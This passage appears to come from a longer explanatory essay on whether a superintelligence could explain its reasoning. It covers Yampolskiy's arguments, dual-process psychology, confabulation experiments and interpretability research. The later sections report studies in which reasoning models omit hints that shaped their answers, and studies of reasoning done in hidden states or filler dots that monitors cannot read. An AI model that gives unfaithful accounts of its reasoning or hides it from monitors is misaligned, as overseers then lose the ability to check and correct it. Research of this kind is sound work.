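### Is there an IQ threshold?

For his second claim, Yampolskiy uses a different idea of explanation, describing the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that it was correct. A chess program might explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. Such a proof doesn't mention the program's weights, so it could be perfectly accurate even if nobody knew how the program had found the move.

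By this standard, some explanations are both accurate and easy to follow. The queen sacrifice on e8 in the earlier puzzle led to mate so quickly that a beginner could check it. Yampolskiy concludes that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable, which is therefore too strong unless he counts every short proof as trivial. He is more convincing when he says that some proofs are too long for a person to survey. He adds that one could in principle rewrite any neural network as a huge set of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand.

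Yampolskiy then argues that understanding requires a certain level of intelligence. Universities use entrance tests because they think some courses need more ability than others. Applicants to graduate programmes in mathematical sciences average 163 on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American admissions test, compared with 148 for applicants in history. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from will probably hear about a seed and an egg, because she wouldn't understand an explanation that involved DNA. Yampolskiy thinks the gap between people and a superintelligence would be at least as large as the one between a child and an adult. He predicts that people could not grasp any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever tested that high, and he suspects the real limit is lower.

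These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. People who want to study mathematics have usually chosen it because they like it and have practised it for years, so the difference in scores doesn't show a threshold that historians could never cross. The child will grow up and may become a doctor. The explanation she heard at five was simplified but true as far as it went, and she could build on it later. Adults have already grown up, so a superintelligence's simplifications might be all they ever get.

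IQ scores rank people against each other, on a scale where the average is 100 and a standard deviation is usually 15 points. A score of 250 would be ten standard deviations above the average, which is so rare that no human population could be large enough to calibrate the test. An IQ of 250 is therefore not a measured quantity, and we can't use it to judge how hard a concept would be to grasp.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He argues that if decisions correspond to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation, though he concedes that the correspondence may not preserve what the decisions are about. But a machine using the same axioms couldn't prove those statements either, so this limit again gives the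 machine no advantage over people.

His comparison of memory is more telling. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and he imagines a machine that holds a trillion. He grants that people and machines might be equivalent given infinite time, but says that in practice people would fail to understand some of the machine's explanations. Complexity theory describes the same gap between what is possible in principle and in practice, and this gap doesn't depend on IQ.

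He once made a related argument that a person could never fully understand some possible minds, because a human brain has a finite number of possible states and those minds have far more. Nobody could go through a larger mind state by state, but people often understand things that have more states than they could ever list. For example, a child can learn the rules that generate all possible chess positions, though nobody has seen more than a tiny fraction of them. How well people could understand a superintelligence this way depends on whether its thinking follows rules that are compact enough to learn.

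### More than one ladder

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no single scale ranks all minds by intelligence. IQ scores and comparisons with dogs and ants encourage people to imagine such a scale, with a superintelligence higher up. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and a mind that does well with some will do badly with others. To give each mind a single score, someone would have to list the kinds of task and decide how much each one counts, and two equally reasonable schemes might give the same system quite different scores.

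Kelly made a similar argument using animals. Squirrels can remember where they left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and there is no agreed way to rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that language models already beat the average person on IQ tests. This doesn't show that the models have the other abilities that usually go with a high score in people.

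The objection works well against Yampolskiy's threshold but has less force against Bostrom's definition. If a machine were better than people at every task, it would rank above them however the tasks were weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a machine is much less likely than one that combines superhuman strengths with surprising gaps. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as brains and machines are built differently. That forecast could be wrong even if they are right that intelligence has no natural scale.

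A machine could also have thoughts beyond people's grasp without being more intelligent overall. Using one concept that people couldn't form would be enough, even if the machine was hopeless at everything else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its design and goals are so unlike those of any animal. People have some idea of what even an octopus is doing, because it has to find food and a mate. The stranger a mind is, the easier it is to miss what it is doing, so a machine could be hard to understand well before it was superior.

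Image recognition already provides a small example. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet a neural network will confidently mislabel it, perhaps identifying a strawberry as a toy poodle. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that the networks were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer this interpretation to the conclusion of many critics that such networks understand nothing about the objects they label.

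Nobody can see those features in a photograph, any more than McGinn's imaginary mind could perceive an atom. But researchers worked out that the features exist, and they can test how much a network depends on them by changing the images and seeing how its answers change. They have learned something about a way of seeing that they don't share, although they have no idea what it would be like to notice a strawberry that way.

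## What does human intuition teach about explaining fast thought?

People often can't name the features their judgments depend on, but other people can sometimes find them. In 1993 Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't describe how they knew. The researchers took them back through particular cases in detail and found a range of signs the nurses had been responding to. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Kahneman and Klein report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

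People might learn a good deal from a very fast machine if they could question it in the same way. That depends on how much of the thinking behind an intuition anyone can recover, and on whether a machine's intuitions would be similar enough to human ones for the comparison to help.

### Association and recognition

When someone works out change at a till, the amount may simply come to mind, or she may have to do the subtraction. Sloman (1996), in *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, attributes these two experiences to separate systems. The associative system works with similarities and things that tend to occur close together in time. The rule-based system manipulates symbols, such as words or numbers, using rules that hold whatever the symbols stand for.

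Sloman's main evidence is that people can believe two contradictory answers to the same problem at once. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, who studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and marched against nuclear power. They are then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Some 80 to 90% choose the feminist bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Yet many people who accept this still feel drawn to their first answer. Sloman thinks the associative system keeps producing that answer after the rule-based system has rejected it.

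In *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, Gigerenzer and Regier (1996) offer a simpler explanation for part of the result. When people read the two options side by side, about 30 to 40% seem to take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. On that reading, their answer is not a mistake, and it doesn't take two systems to produce it.

Kahneman describes fast thinking as an associative machine. He demonstrates this by printing the words "Bananas" and "Vomit" next to each other, an example that Good Medicine's *Our minds work associatively* (2012) reproduces for psychotherapists. Most readers feel faint disgust and imagine that bananas made someone sick, though nothing on the page connects the two words. For a short while, they also recognise related words such as "nausea" or "yellow" more quickly. Only a few of the ideas that the words call up become conscious.

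The same chapter of Kahneman's book also reported that subtle cues can change people's behaviour, for example that reading words related to old age makes them walk more slowly. *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck* (Schimmack, Heene and Kesavan, 2017) warned readers not to rely on those studies. According to Mind Hacks' *The Social Priming Studies in “Thinking Fast and Slow” are not very replicable* (2017), Kahneman replied that he had placed too much faith in studies with too little statistical power, and that the effects could not be as large or as robust as his chapter suggested. His concession concerned effects on behaviour such as walking speed. Psychologists have much better evidence that one word speeds up the recognition of a related one.

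Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, took some of the mystery out of intuition by studying chess players. In an experiment that he and William Chase published in 1973, a master, a good club player and a beginner each looked at a chess position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. With positions from the middle of real games, which had about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the beginner. His memory was not better in general, but he had learned to see familiar groups of pieces, and a random board has few of them. (Later experiments with more players found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards, probably because a few familiar patterns turn up there by chance.)

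Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. Gobet and Chassy explain in *Expertise and Intuition* how these patterns could suggest moves. A player might learn that when the pawns near the king stand in a certain way, an attack with a bishop sacrifice is worth considering. At first he works this out slowly, but later he thinks of the attack as soon as he sees the pawns. In one study, a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds each, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5%. Kahneman quotes Simon's conclusion that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition."

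If Simon is right, people can explain an intuition by finding the pattern that the expert recognised and the experience that made it meaningful. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this was hopeless because he believed that an expert stores a chess position as "an unanalyzable whole", so any list of its features would leave out what the expert saw. Gobet and Chassy are closer to Simon. They point out that the brain perceives in a series of specialised steps, and that chess players choose worse moves when a second task occupies their working memory, so even expert play involves some analysis. But they think Simon's small patterns cannot fully explain how experts grasp a whole position, so they add larger ones.

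### Feedback and confidence

An expert who can't give reasons may still deserve trust. Kahneman spent much of his career studying bad intuitions and the psychologist Gary Klein spent his studying good ones, but they agreed on two conditions for such trust. The environment must be regular enough for the available signs to predict the right answer, and the expert must have had a proper chance to learn those signs.

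Firefighters often meet both conditions. Klein found that commanders at a fire usually think of a single plan, imagine carrying it out, and act on it if it seems to work. Kahneman's example of failure came from his own service in the Israeli army, where he interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. The officer school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as confident about the next candidate.

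The two conditions should apply to any mind that learns from experience, however fast it is. A program that plays chess against itself gets a clear result after every game, but a machine that recommends a constitution can't first test it in thousands of countries. Its intuitions about constitutions might therefore be no better than Kahneman's about officers. It could run simulations, but they would be only as good as its assumptions about how people behave.

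A 1970 study by Goldberg suggests that outsiders can predict an expert's intuitive judgments without reproducing the thinking behind them. Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then found the weighted sum of the 11 test scores that best predicted that clinician's judgments. These formulas were almost always more accurate about the patients than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to inconsistency, since clinicians often judge the same case differently on different days and a formula doesn't. The formula shows roughly which scores a clinician relied on, but the clinician presumably didn't calculate a weighted sum.

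### Reasons that people make up

Asking people for their reasons is much less reliable. The social psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the evidence in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). In one of their experiments, passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested that it might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

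In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words, including, for some, "ocean" and "moon". When later asked to name a detergent, those students were more likely to say Tide. Across eight word pairs of this sort, memorising the pair raised the share of students who gave the associated answer from about 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember the words, but they hardly ever mentioned them as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

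Nisbett and Wilson also described some of the experiments to people who had not taken part and asked what would have influenced them. These observers gave much the same answers as the participants. The participants therefore seemed to explain themselves as an outsider would, from general beliefs about why people like things rather than by looking at their own thinking.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues got people to explain choices they had never made. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in about 13% of these trials, and including those who later claimed to have suspected something brought the total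 to no more than 26%. In the rest, people accepted the wrong photograph as their choice. Some gave reasons that could only have come from that photograph, such as liking the woman's earrings when the woman they had chosen wore none.

The decisions in these experiments hardly mattered, and Nisbett and Wilson deliberately picked influences that nobody would suspect. Someone who rents a flat because it is cheap can usually say so correctly. But she may be right, by Nisbett and Wilson's argument, only because low rent is an obvious reason that a stranger would also have guessed.

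A made-up explanation can still be good for some purposes. *Intelligence, Fast and Slow*, a forum post, compares 6 × 3 with 6 × 33. An adult asked to explain why 6 × 3 is 18 may add three sixes, although she recalled the answer from memory. If she has to explain why 6 × 33 is 198, she can probably describe the steps she took. Adding three sixes shows why the answer is 18, but not how she got it. Language models explain simple sums in much the same way.

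### What experts leave out

Experts also leave out a great deal when they teach a skill. Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation that opens a patient's airway through the neck. The researchers compared each lesson with a list of 46 steps they had compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the lessons omitted 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. The surgeons explained how to perform only 13% of the actions.

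After years of practice, the surgeons no longer noticed many of the steps, so they presumably weren't hiding anything when they left some out. In interviews, they described 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% in response to detailed questions, which still left about a third unexplained.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala retells Klein's story of a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a burning kitchen just before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he didn't know about. He first attributed his decision to extra-sensory perception. In a later interview, he recalled that water was having little effect on the fire and the room was much too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire.

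This explanation is convincing, but nobody can test it by sending him back into the same kitchen with a noisier fire, and people can make up reasons even in a careful interview. The nurses' signs are better supported because other nurses could confirm them with other babies. A neural network is easier to test than a firefighter because researchers can change one detail of its input and run it again.

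### Ramanujan's notebooks

Recognition explains a chess master's good move more easily than it explains a discovery. In January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras who was largely self-taught in mathematics, sent G. H. Hardy at Cambridge about 120 results with hardly any proofs. Hardy already knew some of them and proved others, but he was completely baffled by a few. He decided these had to be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them.

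Hardy brought Ramanujan to Cambridge and worked with him for years without learning how he found his results. Hardy later wrote that Ramanujan reached them by a mixture of argument, intuition and induction, of which he was "entirely unable to give any coherent account". Ramanujan sometimes credited his family's goddess, much as the lieutenant credited extra-sensory perception.

Ramanujan died in 1920, aged 32, leaving notebooks that contained more than 3,000 results. The mathematician Bruce Berndt, with help from others, spent about two decades proving those that still lacked proofs, and published the last of five volumes in 1998. Nearly all the results were correct. But Ramanujan could be badly wrong. His first letters to Hardy included a formula for counting prime numbers that was much less accurate than he claimed.

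One of Ramanujan's simplest discoveries shows that understanding can come long after proof. A partition of a number is a way of writing it as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring their order. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. The number 9 has 30, 14 has 135 and 19 has 490. Ramanujan noticed in a table that every number ending in 4 or 9 seemed to have a multiple of five partitions. His proof, published in 1919, uses algebra with infinite series. It shows that the total is always a multiple of five, but it gives no way to sort the partitions into five equal groups.

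In 1944 the young Freeman Dyson guessed how to do this. Take the largest number in a partition, subtract how many numbers the partition contains, and find the remainder after dividing by five. For the partitions of 4, this gives:

| Partition | Largest number | How many numbers | Difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 + 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
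| 2 + 1 + 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 2 |

Each remainder occurs exactly once, so the five partitions fall into five equal groups. In 1954 Oliver Atkin and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer proved that Dyson's method works for every number ending in 4 or 9. Mathematicians had known for 35 years that Ramanujan's claim was true before they could prove it by sorting the partitions into equal groups.

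Some of his last work took even longer to understand. A few months before he died, he sent Hardy 17 examples of what he called mock theta functions, without a clear definition. Mathematicians proved many facts about the examples, but nobody explained how they fit into a wider theory until Sander Zwegers did in 2002.

Ramanujan may have relied less on intuition than the legend suggests. Berndt thinks Ramanujan derived most of his results on a slate, because paper was expensive, and copied only the conclusions into his notebooks. If so, later mathematicians were often replacing steps he had rubbed out.

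### The human as slow checker

One might compare a fast machine to human intuition and its human supervisors to slow, deliberate thinking. In *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, Riedmiller (2025) makes a similar comparison within AI. She matches neural networks with Kahneman's System 1 and programs that follow explicit symbolic rules with System 2, and argues that intelligent behaviour requires both. If people took the slow role, they could use a machine's ideas that they would never have had themselves, provided that checking an idea was easier than having it. Hardy's dealings with Ramanujan fit this quite well, as do the spectators who checked the queen sacrifice by replaying the moves.

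Kahneman's own description of the two systems, in the book excerpt *Of 2 Minds*, is less comforting. He writes that slow thinking usually adopts the suggestions of fast thinking with little or no change. There may be no sign that anything is wrong, and slow thinking is much too slow to take over routine decisions. The software engineers who approved twice as many changes as before without comment behaved in much the same way.

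Slow thinking also gets its material from fast thinking. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* makes this objection to the view that fast System 1 thinking is error-prone and slow System 2 thinking is reliable. A mathematician checking a proof can't examine every step with equal suspicion, so she stops at steps that look odd. She learned what looks odd from years of reading human proofs, so she might miss a mistake that no human would make.

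A person's intuition and deliberate thought share the same memories and aims, while a supervisor and a machine may have very little in common. A machine also isn't confined to intuition. Riedmiller's argument relies partly on mistakes in formal reasoning that newer language models make much less often, and the Leela chess network looked ahead to some extent even in a single pass. A superintelligence would presumably do its own deliberate thinking, perhaps faster than people have intuitions. A human checker would then be repeating work that the machine had already done more carefully, and the main reason to keep her would be that people didn't trust the machine.

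### A mind that sees at once

Perhaps a superintelligence would be more like a chess master among beginners, who sees immediately what they have to work out. People would get its results without the steps. They could fill in the steps later, as Berndt did for Ramanujan's notebooks, but a fast machine would produce new results long before they finished.

The comparison assumes that people could eventually fill in the steps. Masters and beginners learn from the same sort of games, and Ramanujan wrote his results in symbols that Hardy could read. On Simon's account, a master worked out many of his patterns slowly before they became automatic, so he could once have given reasons for them. A machine that learned by adjusting its parameters over billions of examples may never have had such reasons. People might find some afterwards, as chess players try to do with engines' moves, but these would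 be human reasons for a conclusion that the machine had reached another way.

Saying that the machine would "see" the answer is also misleading, because "see" implies that the answer is right. People can be confident in mistaken intuitions, as Ramanujan was about his formula for the primes and Kahneman was about his predictions of who would make a good officer.

### A teacher and a child

A good teacher knows the steps and chooses the ones her pupil can follow. If a superintelligence could explain itself this way, its greater knowledge would help people.

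People often find it harder to explain something when they know more about it. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a doctoral student at Stanford, asked people to tap the rhythms of well-known songs on a table while listeners tried to name them. The tappers expected the listeners to name about half the songs, but the listeners named 3 out of 120. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads and found it hard to imagine hearing only the taps.

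Teachers get around this partly by watching where pupils go wrong and partly by remembering what they once found confusing themselves. A machine would have no such memories, but it could observe far more pupils than any teacher. It could also use a ten-second pause in a conversation to test hundreds of explanations on a model of the listener. It might therefore be an exceptionally good teacher if it made as much effort with people as most adults make with children.

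But listeners' satisfaction is a poor way for a machine to choose between explanations. Most people in the photograph experiment seemed quite satisfied with their reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. A better test would be whether the explanation lets people do something new, such as predict what the machine will recommend in a case they haven't seen.

Even a machine that taught well might not know how it had reached its own conclusions. It could be like the surgeons, who sincerely tried to teach the operation but left out most of the decisions. This hardly matters to someone learning chemistry, because any correct route to the answer will do. But someone who asks why the machine recommended closing a hospital might get an excellent case for closing it without learning what led the machine to recommend it.

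### Are there really two kinds of thinking?

These comparisons use a division between fast and slow thinking that many psychologists dispute. Kahneman calls his two systems fictitious characters and uses them as a convenient shorthand. Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend a version of the division, but they quote one critic who thinks a single system could explain the same evidence, and others who argue that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules.

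In "The Mythical Number Two" (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh argue that many mental processes mix the features of fast and slow thinking. Psychologists often describe fast thinking as unconscious, unintentional, efficient and uncontrollable, and slow thinking as the reverse, but Melnikoff and Bargh say nobody has shown that these features go together. A skilled typist, for example, starts on purpose and can stop whenever she likes, but she may not consciously know where many of the keys are. Skilled typists asked to fill in a blank keyboard placed only about 15 of the 26 letters correctly.

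Gigerenzer and Regier had made a similar complaint about Sloman. They pointed out that some programs estimate a probability by combining many weak clues, which looks associative, but they also explicitly follow the rules of probability. It is unclear which of Sloman's systems these programs belong to.

Wim De Neys (2023) objects to a different assumption, that some correct answers can come only from deliberation. In his team's experiments, people answered tricky reasoning problems twice, first under time pressure while remembering a pattern of dots, and then with as much time as they liked. Many people were wrong both times, but those who ended with the right answer had often given it at the start, when they had little chance to deliberate. De Neys suggests that several intuitive answers compete, and that people begin to deliberate when two of them are about equally strong and they feel unsure.

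There is still evidence that some reasoning is more demanding. *Dual Processing in Reasoning* (2006) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments while a second task occupied their attention. In some arguments, logic and belief conflicted. For example, if all mammals can walk and whales are mammals, it follows that whales can walk, although nobody believes it. The second task made people worse at judging these arguments, but not those in which logic and belief agreed. Evans and Stanovich define deliberate thinking partly by its heavy demand on working memory, whether or not it is slow.

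If fast and slow thinking are only the ends of a continuum, the experiments on stockings, photographs and surgery remain valid, because none of them depends on a division into two systems. But in that case speed is a poor guide to whether anyone can explain a thought, because a quick answer may have followed a rule that the thinker could state, while a long deliberation may depend on a hunch at its most important step. Someone who wants an explanation needs to know which intermediate results the answer depended on, and how many of them the thinker can report. That is often a matter of degree, as with the surgeons, who could report more of their steps when asked the right questions.

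## Can today's AI models say how they reach their answers?

Researchers can record every number that a language model computes, so they can compare what the model writes about a calculation with the calculation itself. Psychologists can't look inside a surgeon's head in the same way to find the steps she left out of her explanation.

### Adding 36 and 59

In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It answered 95 without writing out any steps. The researchers then traced which parts of its internal activity had led to the answer.

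Researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 using two calculations running side by side. One estimated the rough size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other dealt only with last digits, using something like a memorised addition table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

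When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, and the method does show that the answer is right. But when the researchers traced the sum again in this longer conversation, they found the same two calculations as before.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to add separately from learning to explain addition. Training adjusted its parameters until its sums came out right, and nobody showed it how to do a sum in a single pass. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written. In this respect it was much like Nisbett and Wilson's participants, who seemed to explain their choices from general beliefs about why people choose things.

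Other models probably use this method too. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already reported something similar, with some parts of a network estimating the size of the answer and others working out properties such as whether it is odd or even.

Tracing can also uncover calculations that nobody would think to ask about. Anthropic's researchers noticed that the part of the network that handled "6 plus 9" was active when the model read lists of academic references. In one case it was predicting the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the model could get the right year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" part with the one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998.

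This work reaches the mechanism, one of the four levels of understanding, but only partly and for short tasks. Anthropic says that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on simple prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. A person needs a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours for every 50 words, a 5,000-word chain of thought would take 300 hours, even if longer texts were no harder per word. At the speeds described earlier, a model could write those 5,000 words in little more than a minute.

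### Hints that models don't mention

The model explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the written steps could be the ones that led to it.

Today's AI models can sometimes say how they reach their answers. When Anthropic's researchers asked a Claude model for the square root of 0.64, it wrote out its working, and the researchers found the intermediate step, the square root of 64, in its internal activity. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't easily calculate, it sometimes claimed to have done the calculation although they could find no sign of one. If they suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

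Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested this on a larger scale in "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, or an answer hidden in the data that accompanied the question. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the model acknowledged this in its chain of thought.

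Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mentioned it in 39%. When the hint told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude acknowledged using it 41% of the time and R1 19%. The chains of thought that omitted a hint were usually longer than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving hints out to save space. Further training that rewarded correct answers made one model mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

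A reader of one of these chains of thought could follow the argument for A without learning that the model chose A because of the professor.

But these hints were very easy to use. A model can copy "the answer is A" in a single forward pass, without writing anything down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, replied with "CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite 'Unfaithfulness'" (2025), a study using hints that a model had to work through in several steps. The models nearly always wrote those steps down. Even when a model didn't mention using a simple hint, a second model could usually detect from the chain of thought that it had.

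Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues explain the difference in "Chain of Thought Monitorability" (2025). If a task needs more steps than one forward pass allows, the model has to write intermediate results in its text so that later passes can build on them. Korbak and colleagues think this gives people an opportunity to monitor AI systems, but that developers could easily lose it, for example by rewarding models for chains of thought that look harmless.

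A chain of thought therefore lets people follow a model's reasons best when the task is hard for the model. A more capable network can do more in a single pass, so it needs to write less. A superintelligence might need only one pass for every problem whose steps people could follow, and write out its working only for problems far beyond them.

Models' written reasoning may already be getting less useful. In September 2026, OpenAI said the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was harder to monitor.

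### Reasoning without words

Developers can also build models that do their intermediate reasoning without text. A language model normally reduces the result of each forward pass to a single token. In "Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space" (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues skipped this reduction in GPT-2 and used the internal state at the end of one pass as the input to the next. The model repeated this several times before it wrote its answer.

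An internal state can hold much more information than a token. GPT-2 chooses from about 50,000 tokens, so each one carries at most about 16 bits. The internal state in its smallest version is a list of 768 numbers, which could hold about 12,000 bits at 16 bits each. The model surely doesn't use all of that, but it no longer has to choose one word at every step.

Hao and colleagues give the example of a runner who does three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. To find his weekly distance, one can first calculate either the metres he runs each time (180) or the sprints he does each week (9). When the researchers converted the model's first wordless step into the tokens it most resembled, they got both 180 and 9. The model seemed to be keeping both methods available, whereas in writing it would have had to start with one of them.

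A model that reasoned without writing out its steps got 97% right on puzzles that required planning through a network of logical connections, compared with 77.5% for a version that wrote them out. It did worse on school mathematics problems, with 34% against 43%. The experiments used a small, old model, but if the method became better than written reasoning on most tasks, developers would have a strong reason to use it.

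People could still check such a model's answers, but they couldn't follow its reasons just by reading. They would need access to the network and tools to convert its internal states into words, as Hao and colleagues did with the runner. Anyone, including a journalist or a court, can read a saved chain of thought years later, but companies rarely let outsiders examine the internal activity of their best models.

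A model can also produce text that reveals nothing about its reasoning. Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed in "Let's Think Dot by Dot" (2024) that small models, with special training, could learn to solve certain problems by writing a row of dots where the working would normally go. The dots had no meaning, but each one gave the model another place to do internal calculation.

### Can a model notice its own thoughts?

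If the text doesn't show how a model reached its answer, people might ask the model what was going on inside it. Its description of how it did the sum suggests that they should be sceptical of its reply, since a model can write a plausible account of thinking just by imitating people. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic looked for a way to tell imitation from self-knowledge in "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" (2025).

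Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity while it processed a particular word, then subtracted its average activity for other words. The resulting pattern roughly represented the word's concept. He added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, in which he told the model that he might have planted a thought and asked whether it noticed one. Nothing in the conversation revealed the concept, so the model couldn't identify it by imitating people or making a sensible guess.

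Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the most effective strength and layer. In 100 trials without a planted concept, it never claimed to detect one. In some of the successful trials, it reported something unusual before it had written any word connected with the concept, so it can't have worked out what was happening by reading its own answer.

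In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said it was an accident. But if he had also added the pattern for "bread" to its earlier internal activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and give a reason for it. So the model was apparently comparing the word with its earlier internal state, which is a kind of self-knowledge. But the altered state also led it to justify a choice it had never made, as people did in the photograph experiment.

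A success rate of one in five under the best conditions is much too low for people to rely on a model's answers about its thoughts, though asking would be a very convenient way to follow its reasons. Still, Lindsey's results show that some internal states can affect what a model says about itself, which raises the question of which ones.

### A workspace of words

People can report only part of what their brains do. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader whose brain is adjusting her posture and turning lines on the screen into words. She can't describe how her brain does either, but she can describe her plan to go shopping, change it, and use it to decide what to do next.

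Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar division inside Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They first searched for internal states that the model was ready to put into words. Slightly strengthening a state connected with the word "spider", for example, should make the model slightly more likely to write "spider", immediately or later. That might happen by coincidence in one sentence, so they averaged the effect over 1,000 texts.

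The calculation has three parts. Leaving out a rescaling step, it is

word scores = *W* × *J* × *h*

Here *h* is the model's internal state at some layer, written as a long list of numbers. *J* is a table showing how a small change to each of those numbers affects the final layer, on average. *W* is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of the words that the state makes the model more likely to write. The researchers call their tool the Jacobian lens because mathematicians call a table like *J* a Jacobian.

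Only a few of these word patterns are strongly active at once. The researchers use the name "J-space" for the part of the model's internal activity that a small set of these patterns can account for. It makes up less than 10% of the variation in activity at any layer. They had selected it only because the model could report it, so they then tested whether the model also used it for anything else.

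The researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model wrote it. When they replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, the model wrote "Rugby" instead. They also split the model's representation of each concept into the 6 or 7% that lay inside the J-space and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

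The same patterns also carried reasoning that the model did not write out. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must first work out that the animal is a spider. The word "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped it for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of 50 similar problems.

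The model could also work on one thing while writing another. The researchers asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying out a sentence about a painting. As it copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". When they told it to ignore a concept, that concept appeared more often than if they had never mentioned it. People have the same trouble when told not to think of a white bear.

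Many tasks didn't depend on the J-space at all. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish, swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", and set it several tasks:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
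| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

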